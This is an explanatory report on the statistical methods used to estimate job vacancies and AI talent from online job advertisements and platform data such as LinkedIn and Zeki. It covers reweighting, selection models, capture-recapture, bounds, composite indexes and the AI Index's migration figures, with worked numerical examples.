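To estimate vacancy rates by occupation, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses online job advertisements only to divide up totals from surveys, which don't break vacancies down by occupation. *Study on inferring job vacancies from online job advertisements* (Suffian, 2024), on Eurostat's website, had concluded that the advertisements could not yet be used to estimate the total number of vacancies.

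Leythienne (2025), in *Online Job Advertisements as a complementary source for Job Vacancy Statistics*, sets out the solution. Eurostat splits the surveyed number of vacancies according to each occupation's share of online advertisements. It splits the surveyed number of occupied posts according to each occupation's share of employees in the labour force survey. The vacancy rate for an occupation is then

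vacancies ÷ (occupied posts + vacancies)

Suppose a country has 100,000 vacancies and 4 million occupied posts, and software developers make up 6% of job advertisements and 2% of employees. Software developers would then account for 6,000 vacancies and 80,000 occupied posts, a vacancy rate of 7%.

The correction lowered the published rates sharply. Eurostat's earlier indicator divided advertisements by employees, and in 2023 it was highest for sales, marketing and development managers, at 26.6% (Yanatma, 2025, *Most in-demand jobs and skills in Europe*). The combined rate for the same occupation in 2024 was 8.4% (EU Reporter, *Which were the most demanded occupations in 2024?*). The two rates cover different years and use different denominators, but the new denominator alone would only have lowered 26.6% to 21%. Most of the fall probably comes from replacing the number of advertisements with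 the surveyed number of vacancies.

Reweighting corrects the total number of vacancies much better than the mix of occupations, which still comes from the advertisements. If advertisements exaggerated computing jobs as much as they did in the US study of job changes, a country with 4,000 computing vacancies out of 100,000 would appear to have 7,000. Eurostat warns that IT professions may be over-represented. Jobs that aren't advertised online also distort the mix. In *Covering gaps in job vacancy statistics using OJAs*, Leythienne and Homa (2025) found implausibly low rankings for some occupations, such as school teachers. If teachers were 8% of vacancies but 1% of advertisements, the shares of all other occupations would be about 8% too high on average.

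The same bias can distort trends. The combined vacancy rate for manufacturing labourers rose by 4.2 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, the largest increase of any occupation, according to Cyprus Mail's *tech and science roles see drop in job vacancies manufacturing sees rise* (2026). Factories may have struggled to recruit, but the rate would also rise if they had moved their advertisements online faster than other employers.

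An analyst could extend the method to AI by multiplying the number of software vacancies by the share of software advertisements that are for AI jobs. The result would depend on the advertisements for both the software share and the AI share within it. The 2024 release has no breakdown by occupation for eight EU countries, so the estimate would be unavailable for them. They include Ireland, Italy and Luxembourg, which has the highest AI share of advertisements in the EU in Lightcast's data.

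### Correcting Italian job advertisements

Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica measured how much a correction achieves, using 21.4 million Italian job advertisements from 2013 to 2018. They compared the advertisements with new hires in the labour force survey, defined as employees outside public administration who had started work in the previous three months. There were 4.3 million new hires, so the number of advertisements was 395.9% too high by that standard.

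The advertisements fell into 216,720 cells, one for each combination of 20 regions, 12 sectors, 43 occupations and 21 quarters. Of these, 25.4% contained no advertisements. Instead of dropping the empty cells, Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica used a sample selection model, which has one equation for whether a cell has any advertisements and another for how many. The model also estimates the correlation between the unmeasured factors in the two equations. This correlation was 0.99, strong evidence that the empty cells were not missing at random. To separate the two equations, the model needs variables that affect whether jobs appear online but not how many there are. The Italian model used the share of people who bank online as one such variable.

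The table gives the error in the total before and after correction, against two benchmarks.

| | Compared with new hires | Compared with all recent job starters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw advertisements | +395.9% | +40.1% |
| Standard selection model | +63.4% | −53.9% |
| More flexible selection model | +43.4% | −59.5% |

The flexible model removed almost nine-tenths of the error measured against the first benchmark. Against the second, which includes the self-employed and public administration, it turned a 40% overcount into a 60% undercount. The corrected total is about 6.2 million in both columns. Whether that is too high or too low depends on the true number of vacancies, but Italy publishes only a vacancy rate. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica treat new hires as a lower bound on vacancies, since some vacancies never lead to a hire. They advise using the percentages to compare methods rather than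 as exact errors.

The totals also hide much larger errors by occupation. After correction, the estimate for managers was still 3,315.5% too high, or about 34 times the number hired. The estimate for finance was 254.4% too high, and the one for agriculture was 86.3% too low. An estimate of AI demand depends on the mix of occupations and sectors, so it could still be far off after a correction brings the national total close to its benchmark.

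Multilevel regression did worse than the selection models. Its predictions followed the raw advertisements and exaggerated their peaks, which Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica attribute to its random effects.

The selection model can't be used everywhere. In a second test, on 2022 data for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, its predictions were close to new hires in Germany and Italy but not in Spain, where there were too few advertisements. Latvia had advertisements in every cell, so there were no empty cells with which to fit the model.

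Suitable benchmarks are also published late. The detailed survey records that identify new hires by occupation take nearly two years to appear, and the faster series on job starters has no breakdown by occupation. An analyst would have to wait until about the end of 2028 to reweight job advertisements from late 2026.

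## Correcting an estimate when official totals are missing

Reweighting needs official counts of workers in each group, but many countries publish these late, only for very broad groups, or not at all. Without them, an analyst can borrow a correction from countries that have them, estimate the population from the overlap between two lists of people, or publish a range. The first two can produce a precise figure that is badly wrong, because each replaces the missing counts with an assumption.

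### Borrowing a correction from other countries

An analyst can fit a model on countries that have both platform and official figures, then use it to estimate the official figure for countries that have only the platform one. Kashyap and Verkroost (2021), in *Analysing global professional gender gaps using LinkedIn advertising data*, did this for gender gaps in skilled work. In early 2019 they collected the audience sizes that LinkedIn shows to advertisers and calculated the ratio of women to men among members in 234 countries. For 185 of these, they could compare it with the ratio among workers in professional, technical and managerial jobs, using labour force surveys compiled by the International Labour Organization.

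The two ratios had a correlation of 0.71, and the fitted model was

predicted official ratio = 0.29 + 0.79 × LinkedIn ratio

If a country had 50 women for every 100 men on LinkedIn, the model would predict about 69 women for every 100 men in skilled work. The model explained half of the variation between countries. Kashyap and Verkroost tested it by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the countries and predicting the rest, and the average error in the ratio of women to men was 0.17. If a country's true ratio were 0.80, women would be 44% of its skilled workers, and a prediction with an error of that size would be 39% or 49%.

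The LinkedIn ratio was much less accurate for narrower groups. It explained only 13% of the variation in the gender ratio among all managers, and 17% among senior and middle managers. AI workers are an even narrower group. Adding the ratio among LinkedIn members in senior jobs to the model raised the explained variation for skilled work from 50% to 55%, but reduced the number of countries the model could cover to 209.

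### Whether the model carries over

The model was most useful for its predictions for 49 countries with no official ratio, but those predictions are also the hardest to trust. Its average error of 0.17 was calculated from countries that have labour force surveys. Kashyap and Verkroost found that the predictions were more accurate where internet and LinkedIn use were widespread and balanced between men and women. Where women had much less internet access than men, the model predicted more equality than the surveys showed, probably because the women who were online had unusually high status.

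Their comparison of industries shows how badly a correction borrowed from another country could fail for technology workers. In the United Kingdom, information and communication accounted for 14% of men on LinkedIn but 6% of working men, so LinkedIn overstated the industry's share by a factor of 2.3. In India, the figures were 27% and 1%. An analyst who divided India's 27% by the British factor would estimate that 12% of working men were in the industry, roughly twelve times the official share.

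The relationship between two measures can vary even within a country. *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* found a strong correlation between the gender gap in the use of digital technology and the gender gap on LinkedIn in Italy's southern regions, but no significant correlation in the north and centre.

No country has a reliable total of AI workers on which to train a model of AI talent. An analyst could train the model on software developers instead, but would then have to assume that the platform covers AI workers as well as it covers other developers. To test whether the model works where coverage is poor, the analyst can fit it to the better-covered half of the countries with official figures and predict the other half. The usual test, on randomly chosen countries, would not show this. If the errors are much larger than in the usual test, the analyst should not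 apply the model to countries with even lower coverage.

### Small groups and multilevel models

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is useful when official totals exist but some groups have few profiles. A model predicts the share of AI workers in each group from characteristics such as occupation, region and age. The analyst then weights each prediction by the group's official total, as in ordinary post-stratification.

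The difference is that each group's share is a compromise between its own data and the pattern in similar groups. In a simple version,

estimated share = (AI profiles in the group + k × average share) ÷ (profiles in the group + k)

The number k sets how far a group moves towards the average, and the model estimates it from how much the groups differ. Suppose the average share is 5% and k is 80. A region with 20 profiles, 3 of them AI workers, has a raw share of 15% but an estimated share of 7%. A region with 2,000 profiles, 300 of them AI workers, has the same raw share but an estimated share of 14.6%. A region with no profiles gets 5%, whereas ordinary post-stratification would give no estimate. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) explains that the usual way to deal with empty groups is to merge them with others or to use only the separate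 totals for each characteristic, which loses detail.

However, the method also pulls genuine outliers towards the average. If the region with 20 profiles really had a share of 15%, because a large AI laboratory had opened there, the estimate would be less than half the true share. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) reports simulations in which the model omitted relevant characteristics and its estimates for different groups were too similar. An improved version was more accurate, but its uncertainty interval for people aged 45 to 54 contained the true value in only 60% of the simulations. AI work is concentrated in a few cities and employers, so underestimating these outliers is a serious risk for regional estimates.

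Like ordinary post-stratification, the method doesn't correct for AI workers being more likely than their colleagues to have a profile.

The analyst needs official figures for every characteristic in the model. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) gives the example of political surveys, where party identification is a useful predictor but the census does not record it, so analysts have to estimate its distribution from other surveys. In estimates of AI talent, the missing characteristic might be employer type or degree subject.

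### When only separate totals exist

When a statistical office publishes only separate totals for occupation and region, raking assumes that the combinations of the two follow the pattern in the profiles. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) does not make this assumption and calculates the lowest and highest estimates consistent with the published totals. It uses linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a sum under fixed constraints.

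Take the invented country from the raking example, which has 100,000 software workers and 200,000 others, with 120,000 of the 300,000 in the capital. Suppose the model gives these AI shares:

| | Capital | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 4% |
| Other occupations | 1% | 0.5% |

The official totals are consistent with any number of software workers in the capital from 0 to 100,000, so the country could have anywhere from 5,600 to 11,100 AI workers. Raking gives an estimate of 62,000 software workers in the capital, which implies about 9,000 AI workers nationally.

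The range is wide because the AI share is 6 percentage points higher in the capital for software occupations but only half a point higher for other occupations. If the percentage-point gap were the same for both, every possible combination would give the same total.

Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums, using a detailed population table and separate figures for party support in each of the 26 cantons. The ranges were narrow enough to distinguish cantons where support for a proposal was high from those where it was low. In three of the four referendums, even the worst estimates within the ranges were, on average, closer to the results than those of a model that post-stratified only on the population table. But the ranges became much wider when Marbach allowed the effect of party support to vary with age, gender and education. Estimates of AI talent would probably need such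 interactions, since the difference between people in a capital city and people elsewhere is likely to be larger among engineers than among nurses.

### Matching two lists

Researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many people are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) notes that researchers have also used it to estimate numbers of COVID-19 infections, drug users and victims of trafficking.

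Suppose 30,000 AI workers in a country appear on a list of code contributors and 10,000 on a list of research authors, with 5,000 on both. Half of the authors are on the code list. If authors are as likely as other AI workers to publish code, the code list must also contain half of all AI workers, so the total is 60,000. In general,

total = people on first list × people on second list ÷ people on both

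The error from chance alone is small. The variance formula in Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, gives a 95% margin of about 1,100 either way. But the estimate depends far more on whether being on one list makes being on the other more likely. The odds ratio measures this:

odds ratio = (people on both × people on neither) ÷ (people on code list only × people on author list only)

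An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of being on the code list are three times as high for authors as for other AI workers. The analyst can calculate the number of AI workers on neither list for any assumed odds ratio. In the example, it is 25,000 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | People on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,500 | 47,500 |
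| 1 | 25,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 110,000 |

All four totals fit the two lists equally well. An odds ratio of 3 would arise if 60,000 people worked for employers that allow publication, with the two lists independent among them, and another 50,000 worked for companies that allow neither papers nor public code. Two countries with identical lists would get the same estimate of 60,000, even if only one of them had the additional 50,000 people.

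Positive dependence has been common in other applications. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011, assuming the lists were independent. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) recalculated the total using the dependence between lists of homicides in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had at least three lists. In those countries, 68% to 93% of pairs of lists were positively dependent. The new estimate was about 10,000, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4.

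Another example is the size of the web, which Lawrence and Giles estimated in 1998 from the overlap between search engines. They regarded their estimate as a lower bound, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026). A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others gave a total about 2.5 times as large.

Odds ratios from homicide lists are of little use for estimating the number of AI workers, but an analyst could borrow Lum and Ball's approach. In a country with good records, the analyst could use a third list, such as patent inventors, to estimate the dependence between code and author lists. Three lists give seven known counts, just enough to estimate the dependence between each pair if there is no additional dependence among all three. Applying the result to a country with only two lists would still require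 assuming that the lists are related in the same way there.

### Lists of different people, and wrong matches

The formula also requires both lists to describe the same population. Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 people on the code list are hobbyists who don't work in AI, and none of them is on the author list. The correct total is then 20,000 × 10,000 ÷ 5,000, or 40,000, but an analyst who left the hobbyists in would get 60,000.

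Using lists from different years causes a similar error. Suppose a country has 60,000 AI workers at both dates, but a quarter of them leave in between and others replace them. The overlap falls from 5,000 to 3,750 because some people on the code list left before the paper list was made. The estimate rises to 80,000, a third too high. A country with a mobile workforce would appear to have more AI talent than an otherwise identical country where people stay.

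Errors in matching people across the two lists change the measured overlap, and therefore the estimate. If software finds only 4,000 of the 5,000 people on both lists, the estimate rises from 60,000 to 75,000. If it finds all 5,000 but also wrongly matches 1,000 others, the estimate falls to 50,000. Accuracy can differ between countries, since wrong matches are more likely where many people's names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

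Račinskij's correction estimates matching errors from a thoroughly checked sample. Suppose the software reports 4,000 matches, and the analyst checks 3,000 of the 30,000 people on the code list by hand. If the check finds 120 missed matches and 20 wrong ones, the software undercounted by 100 in a tenth of the list, or an estimated 1,000 in the whole list. The corrected overlap is therefore 5,000. This step adds uncertainty, and in Račinskij's simulations the standard error of the corrected estimate was roughly two to five times what it would have been with perfect matching.

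### Linking survey answers to profiles

A survey can measure a platform's coverage directly, because it reaches people whether or not they have a profile. Al Baghal, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Survey and LinkedIn Data*, added questions about LinkedIn to the 2021 wave of a British household panel. They found that 26.2% of respondents had an account. Of those, 41.0%, or about 11% of all respondents, agreed to let researchers link it to their answers.

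University graduates had 5.6 times the odds of having an account compared with people whose qualifications were below A-level, the British school-leaving exams. Among account holders, graduates also had 1.8 times the odds of agreeing to the link. Both differences would lead a linked sample to overrepresent graduates.

More people drop out at later steps. *Linking survey and social media data* (Al Baghal, 2023), a set of slides on an earlier wave of the same panel, reports that of 1,945 respondents, 428 had a Twitter account, 171 agreed to have it linked, 163 gave a username and 127 had a public account with posts to analyse. Payment can reduce these losses. In a separate commercial panel, offering £2 raised the share of Twitter users who agreed from 42% to 61%.

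Once people agree, researchers still have to find their profiles. In *Augmenting Surveys with Social Media Data*, Serodio, Al Baghal and colleagues searched for respondents' LinkedIn profiles by name, employer and job title because LinkedIn had closed the interface that could have supplied the data. Their abstract describes the matching method but doesn't give the rate of correct matches.

An analyst of AI talent may not need to link survey respondents to their platform accounts. Asking respondents whether they have an account is enough to estimate coverage by occupation, and the link is needed only to check whether the platform labels them as AI workers. Finding enough AI workers is harder. Estimating their coverage to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 of them, which would require a general survey of 50,000 workers if one worker in 500 builds AI. If 5% of software workers build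 AI, a survey of 2,000 software workers would be enough, but it would miss AI workers in other occupations.

### Ranges instead of single figures

When an analyst knows how many workers are missing from a platform but not who they are, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The table uses the three-group country from the discussion of reweighting, where the weighted estimate was 40,000 AI workers. The first range assumes nothing about workers without profiles. The second assumes that their AI share is between half and twice that of workers with profiles in the same group.

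| Group | Workers without a profile | AI workers, no assumption | AI workers, half to twice the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software occupations | 80,000 | 16,000–96,000 | 18,000–24,000 |
| Researchers | 70,000 | 3,000–73,000 | 6,500–17,000 |
| Other professionals | 1,000,000 | 5,000–1,005,000 | 7,500–15,000 |
| Total | 1,150,000 | 24,000–1,174,000 | 32,000–56,000 |

Without an assumption, the upper limit is useless, because every missing worker could be an AI worker. The second range is much narrower. Researchers account for 44% of its width but are 4% of the workforce, so surveying them would improve the estimate far more than surveying software workers.

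The analyst should not report the midpoint, 44,000, as the best estimate. Marbach points out that nothing in the data makes the middle of such a range more likely than the ends.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does this for two human rights lists by varying the odds ratio between them. A useful result to publish is the assumed value at which the conclusion changes. If a neighbouring country is known to have 80,000 AI workers, for instance, the country in the two-list example has more only if the odds ratio is above 1.8.

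A range based on known coverage can still be wrong, because the coverage figure itself may be wrong. In Italy, *Monitoring Gender Gaps* found that LinkedIn's advertising figures were about 150% of the census population for ages 25 to 34, which is impossible, and below 4% for people aged 55 and over. Across all adults, the figure is 32%, which looks plausible and hides the error. LinkedIn mainly infers age from the date of a member's first degree, so it may place many older people in the younger group. An analyst should therefore calculate coverage for each group before relying on the total.

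### Testing whether a ranking survives

A country's lead in a ranking is real only if it is larger than the country's advantage in coverage. Zeki counts 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India and 48,520 in Germany. The following test assumes that Zeki finds between 50% and 80% of the people it tries to count in each country, that its labels are equally accurate in both, and that neither country is known to have better coverage. The percentages are only illustrative because nobody has measured them.

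Under these assumptions, India has 63,000 to 101,000 AI authors and inventors and Germany has 61,000 to 97,000. The table applies the test to this pair and three others in Zeki's data. Its last column assumes, by convention, that every combination of coverage rates is equally likely.

| Pair, leader first | Ratio of counts | Leader is truly ahead in |
|---|---|---|
| United States and India | 4.37 | 100% of combinations |
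| Germany and United Kingdom | 1.41 | 97% |
| United Kingdom and Canada | 1.09 | 67% |
| India and Germany | 1.04 | 58% |

Whether India or Germany ranks higher is close to a coin toss. Assuming that one country has better coverage would largely settle the order, but there are arguments for either assumption. If Germany's coverage is no higher than India's, perhaps because of stricter privacy norms, Germany is ahead in 84% of the remaining combinations. If India's coverage is no higher than Germany's, perhaps because many Indian engineers write code that belongs to foreign clients, India is always ahead.

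Comparing separate ranges can also make a ranking look less certain than it is. The ranges for Germany (61,000 to 97,000) and the United Kingdom (43,000 to 69,000) overlap. But Germany's count is 41% larger, so Germany is ahead as long as neither country's coverage is more than 20% higher than the other's. Marbach's method can avoid this problem by directly calculating limits on the difference between two places.

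### A minimum reporting standard

Survey researchers already have checklists for reporting their methods, such as the Preferred Reporting Items for Complex Sample Survey Analysis, which Al Baghal and colleagues completed. A similar list for AI talent estimates could be short. The table lists five items, filled in for the comparison of India and Germany.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
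| Target population | Who counts, where and when, and the rule that identifies them | People living in India or Germany in 2025 with public AI output, such as papers or models |
| Coverage by country | The share of the target population in the data, with its source | Unknown; assumed to be 50% to 80% in each country |
| Missing countries | Countries that the source excludes or barely covers | China, which Zeki excludes; Russia, which is not among the countries shown |
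| Correction used | The method, the official totals and their date | Counts divided by the assumed coverage; no official totals |
| Range | The lowest and highest estimates, and whether the ranking survives | India 63,000–101,000, Germany 61,000–97,000; order undetermined |

The publisher should also give the uncorrected counts, so that a reader who thinks 50% to 80% is too generous for one of the countries can repeat the calculation with a different range.

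## What the errors do to forecasts and policy decisions

Few people who use talent figures check how well the data cover a country. They are more likely to see the figures in a national AI ranking, a forecast of which country will lead, or a headline about researchers leaving. Each of these involves further calculation, which can shrink or enlarge errors in the original count.

### Talent data inside a composite ranking

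A composite index combines many indicators into one score per country. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, describes nine that cover AI. One of them, Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, ranks 36 countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, publish its formulas and weights, so anyone can calculate how much an error in one indicator changes a country's score.

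The tool first rescales each of its 42 indicators so that the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 100:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

The tool then averages the scores within each of eight groups, such as research or the economy, and averages the group scores. Its weights are the medians of those proposed by four senior members of the AI Index team. The table lists the seven indicators that come from LinkedIn or GitHub.

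| Indicator | Source | Weight in the whole index | Points lost if the score falls from 80 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent concentration | LinkedIn | 2.2% | 0.9 |
| AI hiring rate | LinkedIn | 2.2% | 0.9 |
| Net migration of AI skills | LinkedIn | 2.2% | 0.9 |
| AI skill penetration | LinkedIn | 1.1% | 0.4 |
| Gender equality in AI talent | LinkedIn | 2.9% | 1.1 |
| AI projects | GitHub | 2.9% | 1.1 |
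| Stars on AI projects | GitHub | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| All seven | | 16.6% | 6.6 |

The tool also includes Lightcast's share of job advertisements, but with a weight of zero because it was available for only 39% of the countries. LinkedIn's four economic indicators covered 69% and have reduced weights for the same reason. These adjustments limit the effect of missing countries, but they do not correct a figure that is twice as high as it should be.

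Halving a country's talent concentration lowers its score on that indicator by at least half. The next table shows the effect this would have on four countries in the 2023 ranking, assuming each starts with a score of 80. It also shows the effect of all five LinkedIn scores falling from 80 to 40.

| Country | Published score and rank | Rank with concentration halved | Rank with all five LinkedIn scores halved |
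|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 27.21 (3rd) | 3rd | 4th |
| India | 25.54 (4th) | 4th | 6th |
| United Arab Emirates | 22.72 (5th) | 6th | 7th or 8th |
| France | 22.54 (6th) | 6th | 9th |

In these cases, one bad indicator therefore moves a country by at most one place. The Emirates would fall behind France because the two are only 0.18 points apart. Singapore, which ranked tenth, would pass Japan if its concentration score doubled from 40 to 80. The harsher test is probably too harsh, because uneven coverage inflates talent concentration much more than the hiring or skill measures.

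Errors in the five LinkedIn indicators would not change the top two places. The indicators are worth 10.5 points in total, and the United States led China by 29.9. Even if the United States scored 0 on all five and China scored 100, the United States would still be ahead. China would also keep second place if it alone had the lowest score on all five.

The tool replaces missing values with the median of the other countries, and it almost certainly did this for China's LinkedIn scores, because China is far below the coverage that LinkedIn requires for its comparisons. This matters more in the tool's sub-index of economic competitiveness, where LinkedIn indicators make up a third of the weight. China was second with 27.09 and Luxembourg third with 26.25, so their order may depend on the median LinkedIn values assigned to China. Luxembourg's score is also fragile, because it was among the top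 three countries for hiring, talent concentration and migration. Concentration alone is worth up to 9.5 points, and Luxembourg led Singapore by 4.4.

An error in the leading country's figure can also change other countries' scores when an index sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 100. Suppose the highest talent concentration is 2%, the next highest is 1.6%, the lowest is close to zero, and another country has 0.8%. That country scores about 40. If the leader's true figure is 1%, the highest value becomes 1.6% and the country's score rises to about 50, although its own data has not changed.

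A change in a ranking's method can move a country further than any of these errors. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) revises Stanford HAI's tool and extends its data to 2024. According to AI Spectrum India, the new version has 23 indicators instead of 42 and combines the measures of education, workforce and diversity into a single "Talent" group. The same article reports that India rose from seventh place to third, but the previous release ranked India fourth. Seventh is most likely India's 2023 rank recalculated with the new indicators. If so, the change of method moved India down three places with no change in the country.

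The Global AI Index, from Tortoise Media, also ranks countries on talent, among other things. It uses 122 indicators for 83 countries, but Fattorini and colleagues note that its data are not public, so an outsider can't rerun it with one country's figure halved. As a rough rule, though, in any index that rescales indicators to 0–100, halving a country's score on one indicator lowers its total by at most half that indicator's weight. If platform data made up 10% of such an index, the largest loss would be 5 points, which a reader could compare with the gaps between countries ranked next to each other.

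### How an undercount passes through a forecast

Growth economists often describe research with a formula associated with the American economist Charles Jones:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. The power φ is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find and negative if it makes them harder to find.

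If an analyst counts only a share c of the researchers, the formula gives c^λ times the true output. The table shows the effect of counting half of them.

| Power λ | Output understated by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 16% |

A power below 1 also narrows disagreements between sources. The indicators for China range from 0.24 to 6.2 times the American level. At a power of 0.5, the range for research output is 0.49 to 2.5 times, so either country could still be ahead.

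Those percentages are for a single year. Each year's ideas add to the knowledge available in the next, so the effect of miscounting researchers can grow over time. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate and φ is below 1, knowledge eventually grows at a steady rate too. That rate is δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1), and holding it constant makes the stock of knowledge, A, proportional to L^(λ/(1−φ)). With λ and φ both at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so an analyst who counts half the researchers understates the country's long-run knowledge by 50% instead of 29%. With φ at −1 and λ still at 0.5, the understatement is only 16%.

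Forecasters usually choose δ so that the formula reproduces past output. If the count has always included half the researchers and the power is 0.5, the fitted δ is 41% too high, which cancels the undercount. The forecast becomes wrong when coverage changes. Suppose the number of researchers rises by 20% while coverage rises from 50% to 60%. The count then rises by 44%, and the formula predicts 20% more output when the true increase is 9.5%.

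Published forecasts seldom spell out how they get from talent data to predictions about innovation. Zeki Data (2025) drew ten predictions from its data on 800,000 people, including a dramatic shift in the movement of top AI talent that would start to even out AI innovation around the world. It also described American dominance as eroding fast. Such a forecast relies on the talent data for the direction of movement, then assumes that innovation follows the people.

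The consultancy BCG (2025) used a wider definition and reached a less alarming conclusion. It estimated a net inflow of 32,000 AI workers to the United States over three years and judged that new immigration policies were unlikely to do much near-term damage to the country's ability to attract and keep them. It was more worried about the small group of top researchers, whom it expected immigration policy and cuts to public research spending to affect more. The two forecasts differ partly because they cover different people, so judging between them requires first deciding whether engineers or researchers matter more.

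### Headcounts and the models countries produce

Recent progress gives some support to the view that researchers matter most. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Researchers develop those algorithms, so a country that loses its best researchers should eventually fall behind.

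That argument is about a few thousand people, but national counts include hundreds of thousands. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released 42 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's chapter on 2025. A country could add 10,000 machine learning engineers in banks and hospitals without getting any closer to the frontier, or lose 200 people from one laboratory and stop competing there with almost no change in its headcount.

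AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, which further weakens the link between the number of researchers and their output. If writing code took up half of a researcher's time and AI did all of it, each researcher could do up to twice as much of everything else. A country whose laboratories had those tools could then match one with twice as many researchers who lacked them. The formula would have to multiply the number of researchers by a factor for the help they get from AI, and that factor probably differs between countries at least as much as platform coverage does.

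Measures of the models themselves can help check the headcounts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that China's best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap had already looked small in the spring, when the top American model led by 2.7%, according to Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*.

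A three-month gap is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates of Chinese talent. If China had a quarter as many researchers as the United States, it would produce half as much new research under the formula with a power of 0.5. Relying on its own ideas alone, it would fall another six months behind every year. Either the low estimates miss many Chinese researchers, or Chinese laboratories learn very quickly from work done elsewhere, and probably both. Some of the missing researchers would be people who have never worked abroad and so have little reason to appear on Western platforms. Semafor reports a Hoover Institution finding that more than half of the researchers on papers by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek never left China for study or work.

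The model gap doesn't measure talent either. It depends on computing power and on what competitors publish, and it compares only each side's best systems. It is better than a headcount for judging which country is closer to the frontier, but a ministry can't use it to estimate how many engineers its hospitals will be able to hire.

### What fell by 89%

The AI Index's most quoted talent figure is about migration. According to a highlight in the 2026 report, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers are moving to the United States than in 2017, and the number fell by 80% in the last year alone. That wording describes arrivals, but the chart directly below the highlight on Stanford HAI's website shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures.

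In the chart, American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the highlight describes net flow, the value must have been about 236 in 2017 and about 130 in 2024. Both values fit the rest of the published series, so the 89% is most likely a fall in net flow. Arrivals may also have fallen by about that much, because Stanford HAI reports that both arrivals and departures have declined.

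Net flow can fall much more sharply than arrivals. Suppose 500 people arrived and 264 left in an average month of 2017, for a net flow of 236. If 400 arrived and 374 left in 2025, the net flow would be 26. Net flow would have fallen by 89% but arrivals by only 20%, and the main change would be that more people were leaving. In this example, a government should be asking why people leave, rather than looking at visas as it would if the main problem were a fall in arrivals.

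The choice of starting year also affects how the decline looks. Read as a net flow, the figure rose by more than a third between 2017 and 2022 and then fell by 92%, so the whole decline since 2017 happened after 2022.

The chart shows a 12-month rolling average. The latest values for the other countries, such as −2.42 for Germany and −7.08 for Canada, are all whole numbers divided by twelve, so they must be averages of monthly counts of people. The American figure of 26.0 therefore means 26 people a month, or 312 over the year, compared with about 3,900 at the 2022 peak.

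| Country | Net flow per month | People over 12 months | Share of the country's AI authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +26.0 | +312 | 0.14% |
| India | −16.92 | −203 | 0.40% |
| Canada | −7.08 | −85 | 0.27% |
| Germany | −2.42 | −29 | 0.06% |

Germany's loss of AI talent in these data is 29 people. The American decline is much larger but still small next to a stock of 220,520. Even at the 2022 peak, a year's net migration added less than 2% to the stock. If research output grows with the square root of the stock, that would raise output by about 0.9%. Ten years of migration at the 2025 level instead of the 2022 level would leave American output about 7% lower, if nothing else changed. The loss would be larger if the missing migrants were unusually good researchers, as BCG's argument implies.

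### Moves that show up late

People often update their profiles months after they move. Zeki carries forward the last known country and uses a 12-month average, which Stanford HAI's appendix describes as a way to smooth out such delays, but neither method recovers a move that nobody has recorded yet. Someone who left London for Boston in the autumn of 2025 may still count as living in Britain, and the average then includes a month with one too few US arrivals. Since older moves have had years to appear in the data, the latest year will tend to look worse than the ones before it.

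If arrivals and departures are recorded equally late, the latest recorded net flow shrinks towards zero. The table shows what the true American figure would be if only part of the net flow had been recorded, assuming complete records for earlier years.

| Share of 2025 net flow recorded | True net flow per month | Change since 2017 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 | −89% | −80% |
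| 75% | 35 | −85% | −73% |
| 50% | 52 | −78% | −60% |
| 25% | 104 | −56% | −20% |

Late recording could explain a good part of the drop in the last year, but only a very long delay could explain most of the fall since 2017.

There are signs that the delay is real. In April 2025, Zeki's data showed as many people leaving the United States as arriving, according to Tech.co. The 2026 AI Index implies a net gain of about 130 a month for 2024, nearly the same period. Moves discovered in the meantime would explain the increase. But Zeki also changed whom it counts, going from 800,000 people to 658,000, which could also have changed the estimated flow.

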